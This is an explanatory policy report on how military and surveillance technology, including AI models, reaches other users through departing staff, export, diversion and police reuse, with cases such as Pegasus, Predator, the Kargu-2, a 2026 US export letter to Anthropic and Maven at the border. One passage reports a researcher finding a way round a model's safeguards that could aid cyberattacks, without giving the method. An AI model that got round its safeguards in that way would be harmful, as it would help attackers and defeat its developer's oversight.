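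Armies and gangs would still need skilled people to keep a copied model useful. The drone war in Ukraine changes every few months, and a model that nobody can retrain soon fails against new decoys. Smeets also notes that some cyber commands are not allowed to operate in peacetime, which makes it hard to train and keep good staff, and a copied model would not solve that problem.

Replacing people with a model also removes witnesses. Members of Project Raven objected, resigned and spoke to reporters. If a service had done the same work with a stolen or free model, retrained not to refuse, it would have had fewer employees who could object or speak out. This is an inference from how Project Raven became public, as no public case shows it happening.

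### Cartels and drone training in Ukraine

In July 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Ukrainian security services were investigating whether members of Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, often straight into the target. The investigation reportedly followed a warning from Mexican intelligence. One suspect was reportedly a former member of Mexico's special forces who had enlisted under a false Salvadoran identity.

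The infiltration remains an allegation by unnamed officials, and the 2025 reports did not identify anyone convicted of it. It is plausible, though, because Mexican cartels have dropped explosives from drones for several years and Colombian veterans have fought for Ukraine in large numbers.

The reports concern human pilots and contain no evidence that a cartel obtained military AI. But drones like the Russian one in Zaporizhzhia already fly to their targets without a pilot, so a cartel that obtained working guidance software might not need to send its members to a war to train.

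### AI engineers in court

Prosecutors have brought few cases against AI staff, and those cases involve taken files. The most important recent defendant is Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said that he began stealing in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models in its data centres. He then founded a company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

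Ding's lawyer argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating breaches of company rules as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," the lawyer told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

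In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood, though Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, though each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay nearly 190,000 dollars in restitution and a 2,500-dollar fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

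On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups. It acted under a law it had first used in February, against the Russian broker that bought exploits from Peter Williams, an executive at a US defence contractor. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in the sanctioned entities. That could be a heavier penalty for an investment firm than Ding's sentence was for him, and it gives investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. Some accounts of the sanctions still describe Ding as a convicted spy, which has been wrong since August.

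Earlier cases from the self-driving car industry also led to light punishments. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google before joining Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of it. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, was sentenced to 120 days in 2024.

There is no public evidence that Zhisuan ever built the supercomputer, and the Gillis would have expected one engineer with a pile of documents to fail. Ding did not take model weights, however, and someone who did would have had a working model on the first day.

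### The rules that bind leavers

Since 2022 US law has limited what former intelligence staff may do for foreign governments. Under the US Code's *Requirements for certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees*, people who held the most sensitive posts may never do security work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. For other foreign governments they must wait 30 months after leaving, unless they get a waiver. People who break the rules face civil and criminal penalties. The older rule only required some former staff to report foreign government jobs for two years.

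Each agency decides which of its posts are sensitive enough to require a waiting period, based on what their holders can see. The US Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* defines the restricted jobs as work or advice on national security, intelligence, military matters or internal security, including work done indirectly through a company. The waiting period would probably have stopped recent leavers from joining Project Raven, because CyberPoint worked for a foreign government, the Emirates. It would not have stopped anyone who had left the NSA three years earlier.

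The restrictions apply only to employees and contractors who work for an intelligence agency. They probably don't cover an OpenAI engineer who spends a year helping a regional military command, or a foreign veteran. Other countries' rules have had gaps too. In October 2022 the British government said that up to 30 former military pilots had gone to train China's armed forces. At first it could only warn them, but the armed forces minister promised to make it an offence to continue the training after a warning.

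Export law applies to former staff indefinitely. Americans who help foreigners design, build or operate military equipment are providing "defense services" and need State Department approval, even if they send nothing abroad. ArentFox Schiff's *US Individuals Providing Defense Services Abroad Need a State Department License* stresses that this applies to individuals as well as companies. Prosecutors used this rule against the Project Raven defendants. The State Department can impose civil penalties without proving that people knew they were breaking the rule, but a criminal conviction requires that proof.

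However, the help has to concern an item that counts as military. Teaching a foreign army to use American targeting software would normally qualify, but teaching a foreign company to train a general-purpose chatbot normally would not, even if an army later adopts the chatbot. The rule also excludes ordinary scientific principles and published research, which is the source of much of what AI engineers know.

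Contracts limit some of what former staff can pass on. Companies make staff promise to keep secrets, and people who handle classified information sign agreements that bind them for life. But an employer has to discover a breach and sue, and the former employee and new employer may both be in a country whose courts will not help. Clauses that stop people from joining a competitor are void in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

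Suppose the OpenAI engineer resigns after the year with the military and joins an AI company owned by a friendly Gulf state. The engineer may not reveal classified information or OpenAI's trade secrets, and would need a licence to work on the state's weapons. These rules would otherwise allow the engineer to help the company train better general models, using any other knowledge of how soldiers use them.

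## Export, resale and diversion

Governments and companies also send military technology abroad on purpose. An export is a transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to another country, and a re-export is a transfer from that country to a third. Diversion happens when somebody passes a lawfully supplied item to a user, or puts it to a use, that the supplier or the licence did not allow. Suppose Norway buys an American program for steering drones. Norway would be re-exporting the program if it gave it to Ukraine with the US government's permission. It would be diversion if a Norwegian officer sold a copy to a smuggler, or if the police used the program against protesters when the licence covered only the army.

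### Licences and safety reviews

AI systems that are exempt from AI safety law are still subject to export law. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts military systems only from the Act's own requirements, so a French company that sells a targeting system to a foreign army does not have to produce the documentation the Act requires, but it still needs an arms export licence from the French government.

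Export licensing officials look mainly at who will use a system, where and for what, and whether the buyer is likely to pass it on. They do not normally measure how often it makes errors, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank. Civilian safety reviewers look for such errors but have no reason to ask whether the buyer jails journalists. A face-recognition program that makes many mistakes could therefore get a licence for sale to a close ally, and an accurate, well-documented one could pass a safety review and then be sold to a secret police force.

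The AI Act applies mainly to systems sold or used inside the EU, so civilian products that European companies sell only to customers elsewhere largely escape review, as military systems do. The military exemption therefore matters less for these exports than for sales within the EU, and the export licence is often the only official check on either kind of system.

### The control lists

The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers items designed for military use, and foreign buyers need American permission to pass them on, even after building them into their own products. The Commerce Department's Control List covers many dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. A model trained to steer a missile belongs on the Munitions List. A commercial chatbot remains a civilian product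 even when the Pentagon buys it. A chatbot tuned on military data could fall under either list, and its maker can ask the State Department for a ruling.

Many of the dual-use entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists and enforce them through their own laws. In December 2013 the members added systems specially designed to create, deliver or control "intrusion software", which gets past a device's protections to take data or change how the device runs. The entry covers the servers that operate a spyware product. Security researchers objected that it would also cover ordinary work on software flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. The entry probably does not cover a general-purpose model that can write exploits, because nobody designed the model specially for that. The members decide unanimously and Russia is one of them, so they have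 struggled to add new entries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Under Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, a company may need a licence to export a cyber-surveillance product that is not on the EU's control list, if national authorities tell it that the buyer may intend to use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A company that learns this from its own checks on the buyer must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The clause could apply to AI that sifts intercepted messages or recognises faces. Its weakness is that the authorities depend on sellers for much of the information, and a seller that checks a buyer closely may lose the sale.

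### Pegasus, a licensed export

Israel's Defence Ministry must approve each foreign sale of Pegasus, NSO Group's phone spyware. Pegasus lets its operator read a phone's messages and turn on the phone's microphone and camera. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for fighting terrorism and serious crime. Pegasus is a hacking tool, not an AI system, so any lesson for AI is an inference. But it is a well-documented case of a government licensing a secret capability and customers then using it on people other than the intended targets.

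In 2019 attackers used Pegasus spyware against about 1,400 WhatsApp users, including journalists and activists. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, found with high confidence that Pegasus was used in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement.

Poland has gone furthest in investigating its own use of spyware. In the first week of December 2026, prosecutors there announced charges against nine people (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The justice minister said that a former national prosecutor had requested surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician, and received weekly reports that included confidential conversations with clients. The minister also named the deputy prime minister and two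 relatives of Prime Minister Donald Tusk as targets. These accusations come from opponents of the former government, and the courts have yet to test them. If they are true, and the licence covered only crime and terrorism, this was diversion even though the software never left the Polish state.

Victims elsewhere in Europe have learned much less. Paganini (2026) reports in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* that they face years of litigation because governments treat the surveillance as a national security matter. A government that cites national security to avoid an AI review can therefore also cite it to refuse an explanation to someone the system has harmed.

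In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, on the grounds that NSO had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Americans need a licence to supply a listed organisation with goods or technology under Commerce's control, and officials apply a "presumption of denial" (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). The listing did not stop NSO from selling Pegasus to other countries, or Israel from licensing the sales, but Israel reportedly cut from 102 to 37 the number of countries that could buy its cyber tools that same month.

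In 2025 a group of investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars. The sale needed approval from the Israeli ministry's export agency, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. Kabri's *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* reported that David Friedman, the US ambassador to Israel in President Trump's first term, had become chairman. An NSO spokesperson said that Israel would continue to regulate the company, according to Heise's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*. American investors therefore own a company whose Pegasus customers the Israeli government approves.

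NSO wants to leave the Entity List. Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* suggests that American ownership and a new corporate structure could make the listing irrelevant, because the list covers only foreign companies. New shareholders alone would not be enough, since a company registered in Israel stays foreign whoever owns it. In June 2026, WhatsApp still described NSO as listed, in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WhatsApp seeks contempt ruling against spyware company NSO Group for continued targeting*.

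NSO's legal position in the United States is also unsettled. It argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for, but an appeals court rejected this in 2021, Courthouse News reported. In 2024, federal judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for hacking WhatsApp's users. In 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about 168 million dollars. Hamilton cut the award to 4.4 million dollars and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO has appealed against all three decisions, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

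WhatsApp went back to court in June 2026 and asked Judge Hamilton to hold the spyware maker NSO in contempt for new attacks. She refused on 16 October. According to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), the evidence came from one Meta investigator, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO, and WhatsApp withheld details of the method. It feared that an explanation would teach spyware makers how to hide. An AI company that caught a customer misusing a model would face the same choice between proving the misuse and protecting its detection methods.

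### Predator and the choice of country

Exports of Pegasus go through one government's licensing system, while Tal Dilian's Intellexa group, the seller of Predator, worked through several. Dilian ran a surveillance business in Cyprus until 2019, when police there began investigating a van equipped to break into nearby phones. He then moved the business to Greece. Predator came from Cytrox, a company founded in North Macedonia, and the group also had companies in Hungary and Ireland.

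In 2022 a political scandal broke out in Greece after the discovery that somebody had used Predator spyware to target a journalist and the leader of an opposition party. The government denied using Predator, but acknowledged that December that it had licensed a sale of it to Madagascar. A seller with offices in several countries can apply for an export licence from whichever government is most likely to grant it, and officials in the others may never see the application. The structure of Intellexa, which sells Predator, is not unusual. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, people and other entities in the spyware market across 42 countries.

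The US Commerce Department put four of the group's companies, in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, on the Entity List in July 2023. The list names particular companies, so officials have to add new ones as they appear. The Treasury can also sanction the people behind the companies, as it did with Dilian and several associates in 2024. The Trump administration lifted the sanctions on three Intellexa executives, but not Dilian, in December 2025, according to Villpress' *NSO Group's 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism*.

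An AI supplier could move to another country more easily than a spyware company. Spyware makers need a permanent team to keep finding new flaws as phone makers fix old ones, while a supplier with a finished model could register a company abroad and copy the file there. Most countries would treat the copying as an export, but the authorities could act only if they found out. There is no public case of an AI company doing this with a military model.

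### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. It dives at a target and explodes, and its software can recognise images of targets. In March 2021, the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that the drone was used there in 2020, when the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar.

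The panel found that Kargu-2 drones had reached Libya and that their transfer broke the arms embargo the Security Council imposed in 2011. It also stated that the drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many news articles that spring reported that a machine might have chosen and killed a person by itself for the first time.

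The report does not establish that the drones chose their own targets. The panel wrote that armed drones, including the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops, which is compatible with a human operator choosing each target. It gave no date, place or victim for an attack in autonomous mode. STM's chief executive said an operator has to approve the target. Wreckage can identify the drone, but the operator's settings during an attack would probably appear only in logs, which the panel did not publish.

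The case is much stronger evidence about export, and it concerns a weapon with AI on board. Nobody diverted the drones, since they went to the side Turkey was supporting. A national licensing system protects against buyers the government distrusts, but not when the exporting government itself wants to break an embargo.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The first US export control on AI models already in public use applied to civilian products. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to send Mythos 5 or Fable 5, then its most powerful models, abroad or to give any foreign person access to them anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. This was an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for something the general rules may allow without one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce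 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The trouble began when a researcher at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the safeguards problem also affected models that had been on the market for months.

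Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Allied organisations that used them for cyber defence lost access too. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask for the evidence. They also asked whether models that anyone could download had the same abilities and remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued.

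On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and letting Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security problems itself, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters.

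In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but a letter of this kind does not need their approval, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick could therefore stop and restart a product used around the world without their agreement.

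The letter worked quickly because customers reached the models through Anthropic's servers. If a foreign army had already held a copy of the weights, turning off the servers would not have stopped it from using them.

### Is an answer an export?

When someone in Berlin queries a model running in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that existing rules hardly support treating this as an export.

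Under the Commerce rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's country. When the export control bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. A person who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or code. The bureau had written in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the bureau control remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacks that power now.

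The government's best reply is distillation, which lets a copier gain some of a model's abilities without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay answers that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat showing someone the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is a fair reading of the rules but a weaker guide to the danger, because American agencies say that Chinese companies have already distilled American models on an industrial scale.

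Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested looking at each of a model's answers separately. An answer that explained how to make a controlled missile part would contain controlled technology, whether a person or a machine wrote it. That is a good reason to restrict the answer, but not to block the whole model, since most of its answers contain no controlled technology.

The military rules leave much less doubt, because they cover assistance as well as the transfer of files. A company that ran a targeting model for a foreign army would probably need State Department approval, as the Project Raven team did, even if the army received only the model's outputs. The uncertainty therefore mostly affects general-purpose models, the main kind the Pentagon now buys.

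The withdrawal came a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which left a court little reason to decide whether Lutnick had the power to issue the letter. He could send a similar letter to another company. Kessler told the committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing scheme.

### China's draft list

Four months later, on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to their catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. Of these, 23 concern AI. The catalogue had 134 entries after a revision in December 2023, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023).

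A Chinese draft would prohibit the export of the core technologies of AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure and core government work, and of large models trained on important sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, but it is a reasonable source for the contents of an official draft. The ban depends partly on a model's training data, which a licensing officer can't determine from the weights and would have to learn from the developer's records.

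Beijing's draft AI export rules would cover a company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use it through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing.

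The open-source exemption makes sense, because a government cannot usefully license copies of a file that anyone can download, but it limits what the draft would achieve. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, and foreign criminals and armies could download them as easily as anyone else. The ministries describe the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The revision is still a draft, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

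### Three ways to share a model with an ally

Suppose an American contractor has built a model that suggests targets from drone video, and an allied army wants to use it.

The contractor could keep the model on its own servers and give the allied army logins. It would need State Department approval for the service, but it could monitor the logins and cancel them. An allied officer could still let a neighbouring army use a login, or forward the model's list of targets. The contractor might notice unusual use of the login, but it could not see a forwarded list. The Commerce bureau's older opinions suggest that a company offering a general chatbot in the same way would need no licence.

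The ally would also carry a risk, because it would depend on a foreign supplier and a foreign government during a war. Access can end suddenly, as customers learned in June 2026, so an army in that position has good reason to ask for its own copy.

Copying a controlled model's weights to the ally's computers is an export under either set of American rules. The licence could forbid the ally to pass the model on, and could also cover products made from it. After the transfer, the contractor could not see how the ally used the copy. Lending it to the ally's border police would be diversion, and might bring the model back under the EU AI Act if the ally were an EU member. If engineers there distilled it into a new model and sold that to a third country, they might be breaking the licence, but the Americans would find it hard to prove where the new model's abilities came from.

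The contractor might also hire a foreign engineer to work on the model in Virginia. Letting the engineer open controlled code or weights is a deemed export, although nothing leaves the building. If the engineer was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, the export under the Commerce rules is to Canada, the most recent country of citizenship. Under the military rules it is to every country whose citizenship the engineer has held, including Iran, so the State Department would refuse to allow it. An engineer who becomes a permanent US resident no longer counts as foreign under either set of rules.

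Under the traditional reading of the Commerce rules, there would be no release if a foreign engineer only typed questions into the finished product, as customers do. That use would have counted as an export under Lutnick's first letter, so Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the company's models.

### Promises and inspections

Arms buyers usually sign a promise about who will use the weapons and for what. The United States checks some of these promises through two programmes, Blue Lantern at the State Department for commercial sales and Golden Sentry at the Defense Department for sales between governments. Staff may visit a base and compare the weapons' serial numbers with a list.

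Efforts to prevent diversion have a mixed record even for equipment that inspectors can see. In February 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had passed American weapons and armoured vehicles to militias in Yemen, including fighters linked to al-Qaeda, in breach of their agreements. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that inventories were overdue for about 59 per cent, by value, of the most closely tracked equipment sent to Ukraine. The overdue inventories are not evidence of theft, and the inspector general did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the equipment, but officials could not have used those records to rule out diversion.

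Detecting misuse of supplied equipment is harder than checking that the recipient still has it. In 2018 Guatemalan forces drove jeeps supplied by the United States past the American embassy and the offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, which many people took as intimidation. The jeeps were still with their intended recipients, so inspectors checking serial numbers would have found nothing wrong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later urged the Pentagon to examine whether its Golden Sentry monitoring programme could give reasonable assurance that recipients use equipment only as intended.

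No published record shows how well end-use inspections work for AI models, but they have a predictable weakness. An inspector can confirm that a partner still has a missile, but finding a model file on the right server does not show that nobody has copied it.

Suppliers can monitor use if they run part of the system, but customers who want to keep secrets object to this. NSO has said for years that only its customers operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see what the software collects. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery infrastructure and monitoring customers' systems. Tusk went further, writing on 2 December 2026 that NSO had "full access" to the material collected in Poland. The public evidence for Tusk's claim is thin, and NSO did not answer Starks's request for comment.

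If NSO could not see whom its customers were spying on, it had little chance of enforcing its ban on misuse. If it could, it may have known about the misuse, and a foreign company could see whom the Polish government was spying on. In 2025 Amnesty found evidence that Intellexa had kept remote access to its customers' Predator systems, although spyware companies usually deny having such access.

NSO used to publish some figures on how it policed its customers. Its latest transparency report omits how many customers it rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped over human rights abuses, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*. Outsiders could not audit the company's earlier figures, but they could at least see whether it reported cutting off any customers.

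AI suppliers face the same conflict between monitoring and secrecy. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude Gov, and a foreign army would have even more reason to stop an American company from reading what it asked the model. The customers whose misuse would do the most harm are therefore the most likely to refuse monitoring.

Governments have limited capacity to fill the gap. By July 2026 the Commerce bureau had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest pause since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global. The bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

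A licence could instead require a partner's copy of a model to stop working unless the supplier renews a key every month. The supplier could refuse to renew if it learned of misuse, and would not need to read the partner's questions. Skilled engineers with full control of the computer could probably extract the weights while the model was running, but a police force without such engineers could not. A partner might accept these terms for an office assistant, but probably not for air defences that would fail if a US official missed a renewal date.

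## Reuse in policing and commercial products

A military system can also reach new users at home through reuse, when the builder or owner of a system made for an exempt customer puts all or part of it to another purpose. Unlike theft, reuse has the owner's agreement, and unlike the diversion of an export, it doesn't break the supplier's conditions. It is often lawful. Because reuse involves no break-in to investigate and usually requires no licence, a system can change purpose without any official deciding that it should.

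Some reuse has benefited almost everyone. The US military built GPS to guide its own ships, aircraft and weapons, and ambulance drivers now depend on it. Reuse also spreads costs. If software for spotting small drones costs 30 million dollars to develop, an army that splits the cost equally with nine civilian agencies pays 3 million. The agencies also get software that soldiers have already tried out. Lopez (2025), in *Dozens of federal agencies initiate counter-UAS collaboration*, quotes Daniel Tamburello of the Department of Homeland Security as saying that joint buying would be "the best value for the taxpayer".

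The main argument against reuse is that a system that works in a war may work badly in a city. Suppose a face-recognition program recognises half the wanted people who pass its camera and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. At a checkpoint where 100 of 1,000 passers-by are enemy fighters, it flags 50 fighters and about one other person, so 98 per cent of its alerts are right. Outside a stadium, where 10 of 50,000 people are wanted, it flags 5 of them and 50 innocent people, so only 9 per cent of its alerts are right. An army's test report would not show this drop. The people flagged in the city are also citizens, who have rights against the state that enemy soldiers do not.

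### Three moves from war to policing

A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity numbers and location. Harris, a Florida defence contractor, first made its StingRay model for military and intelligence agencies. In 2011 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, let Harris sell the devices to state and local police on condition that they coordinated with the FBI first. The FBI made police forces promise secrecy, and some prosecutors dropped charges to avoid explaining how officers had found a suspect. A congressional committee reported in 2016 that the Justice and Homeland Security departments had 434 simulators and had spent about 95 million dollars on them between 2010 and 2014. By 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union had counted 75 agencies in 27 states and Washington, D.C. that owned them.

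The commission's approval was about radio equipment. Whether police needed a warrant came up later, partly because Daniel Rigmaiden, a defendant in a tax fraud case, worked out from prison how investigators had located him. In 2015 the Justice Department began requiring its own agents to get warrants in most cases. That same year a Baltimore detective testified that the city's police had used the device about 4,300 times since 2007. The devices are still spreading to new purposes. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) lists them, under their other name, IMSI catchers, among the tools governments use to monitor migrants.

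The second case also involves Baltimore. In 2007 the US Air Force sent a system called Angel Fire to Iraq. An aircraft photographed a whole city about once a second. After a roadside bomb went off, analysts could go back through the pictures and follow the people who had planted it. Ross McNutt, who had led the project, left the Air Force and founded Persistent Surveillance Systems to sell the idea to police. The company flew over Baltimore for about 300 hours in 2016. Private donors paid for the flights, and the mayor and city council did not know about them. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the flights that August.

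Baltimore's second attempt was public. The city's spending board approved a contract in April 2020, and from May to October planes covered about 90 per cent of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single dot, too small to recognise, but analysts could follow a dot back to a home address or forward to a street camera. On 24 June 2021, almost eight months after the flights ended, the federal appeals court in Richmond ruled by eight votes to seven that looking through this data was a search, and that doing so without a warrant violated the Constitution. The programme was unlawful even though Baltimore had put it through hearings, a vote and an independent evaluation, which is more than most reused systems get.

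The third and largest move is through a law that, since the 1990s, has let the Pentagon give surplus equipment to police, who pay little more than the cost of transport. Equipment originally priced at more than 7 billion dollars has gone to about 8,000 agencies. Much of it is ordinary, such as office furniture and blankets, but it also includes rifles and mine-resistant vehicles. President Obama restricted the programme in 2015 after police used armoured vehicles against protesters in Ferguson, Missouri. President Trump lifted the limits in 2017, President Biden brought many of them back in 2022, and Trump signed an order in April 2025 calling for more transfers.

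Supporters say the equipment cuts crime, but a 2017 study by the economists Vincenzo Bove and Evelina Gavrilova that found this effect relied on unreliable records of who had received what. Anna Gunderson and colleagues showed in 2021 that the effect disappeared with better data. Checks on recipients have also been poor. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office invented a police agency, applied in its name and received more than 100 controlled items worth about 1.2 million dollars, including night-vision goggles.

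None of these three programmes involved modern AI, but in each one officials checked whether the equipment worked and who should get it, and left the courts and the press to examine its effect on the public. The Pentagon still owns the rifles and vehicles in the surplus programme and can take them back, an option that has no equivalent for software.

### Maven at the border

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and battlefield data system, is the best-documented recent case. US Northern Command, the military headquarters for North America, uses it to support the Trump administration's border mission. Breaking Defense's *Border mission drives joint data sharing* (2025) quotes David Markowitz, the Army's chief data officer, as saying that Northern Command's Maven takes in "things the Army could never legally have access to", such as police and Homeland Security data. Northern Command may hold that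 data because it has different legal powers. The Army's own system also feeds into Maven, and Markowitz described users moving between the two with the same identity and access rights.

In this case the military kept the software, and civilian data was brought into it. The main protection against soldiers seeing police files is therefore the system that checks each user's identity.

Army engineers have since begun to build forecasting models inside Maven. They started working with the border task force in May 2026, according to *Advancing the frontline* (Mills, 2026). The models are meant to predict where people will cross, so that commanders can send mobile radars or quick reaction forces there in advance. Soldiers patrol alongside agents of Customs and Border Protection, the civilian agency responsible for the border.

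Mills, who works for the engineers' command, describes weekly data cleaning, manual checks of unusual results and validation before commanders rely on the forecasts. The people who build the models do all of these checks. The stated target is an accuracy rate of "three to five standard deviations", but a standard deviation measures how spread out a set of numbers is, so commanders cannot tell from the target how often a forecast will be wrong. A more basic problem is that the models learn from past detections, and radars detect people only where the Army has put radars. Mills mentions no correction for this, and without one the Army could keep sending equipment to places that already have it.

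The White House rules on federal AI probably don't apply here, because a system for commanding military forces counts as a national security system even when the forces are helping with a civilian job. A European army that did the same would probably have a weaker claim to an exemption, because the AI Act does not exempt border control.

### Drone defence at the World Cup

The Pentagon's counter-drone programme comes closest to a proper review before reuse. In August 2025 the department set up a task force to deal with small drones, and about 50 agencies attended its first summit that November. One aim was to let security staff at the 2026 football World Cup buy equipment that the department had, in Lopez's words, "rigorously tested". In February 2026 the task force opened an online shop for approved equipment. Other federal agencies can use the shop, which is due to show how each product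 performed in tests against different threats, according to the War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force Announces Counter-UAS Marketplace*. JBSA News reported that the department supplied mobile equipment to National Guard units for the tournament, and that this equipment would go to military bases and other important sites afterwards.

Lattice, software made by the US company Anduril, connects all this. It combines data from cameras, radars and other sensors and uses AI to detect and track objects. The task force chose it as the common control system under an $87 million order that also lets civilian agencies buy it, according to COTS Journal's *JIATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*, which carries the company's own description.

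Anduril's Lattice software has moved in both directions between military and civilian use. One of the company's first customers was US Customs and Border Protection, which put Anduril's surveillance towers along the Mexican border. In March 2026 the US Army signed a contract with the company worth up to $20 billion.

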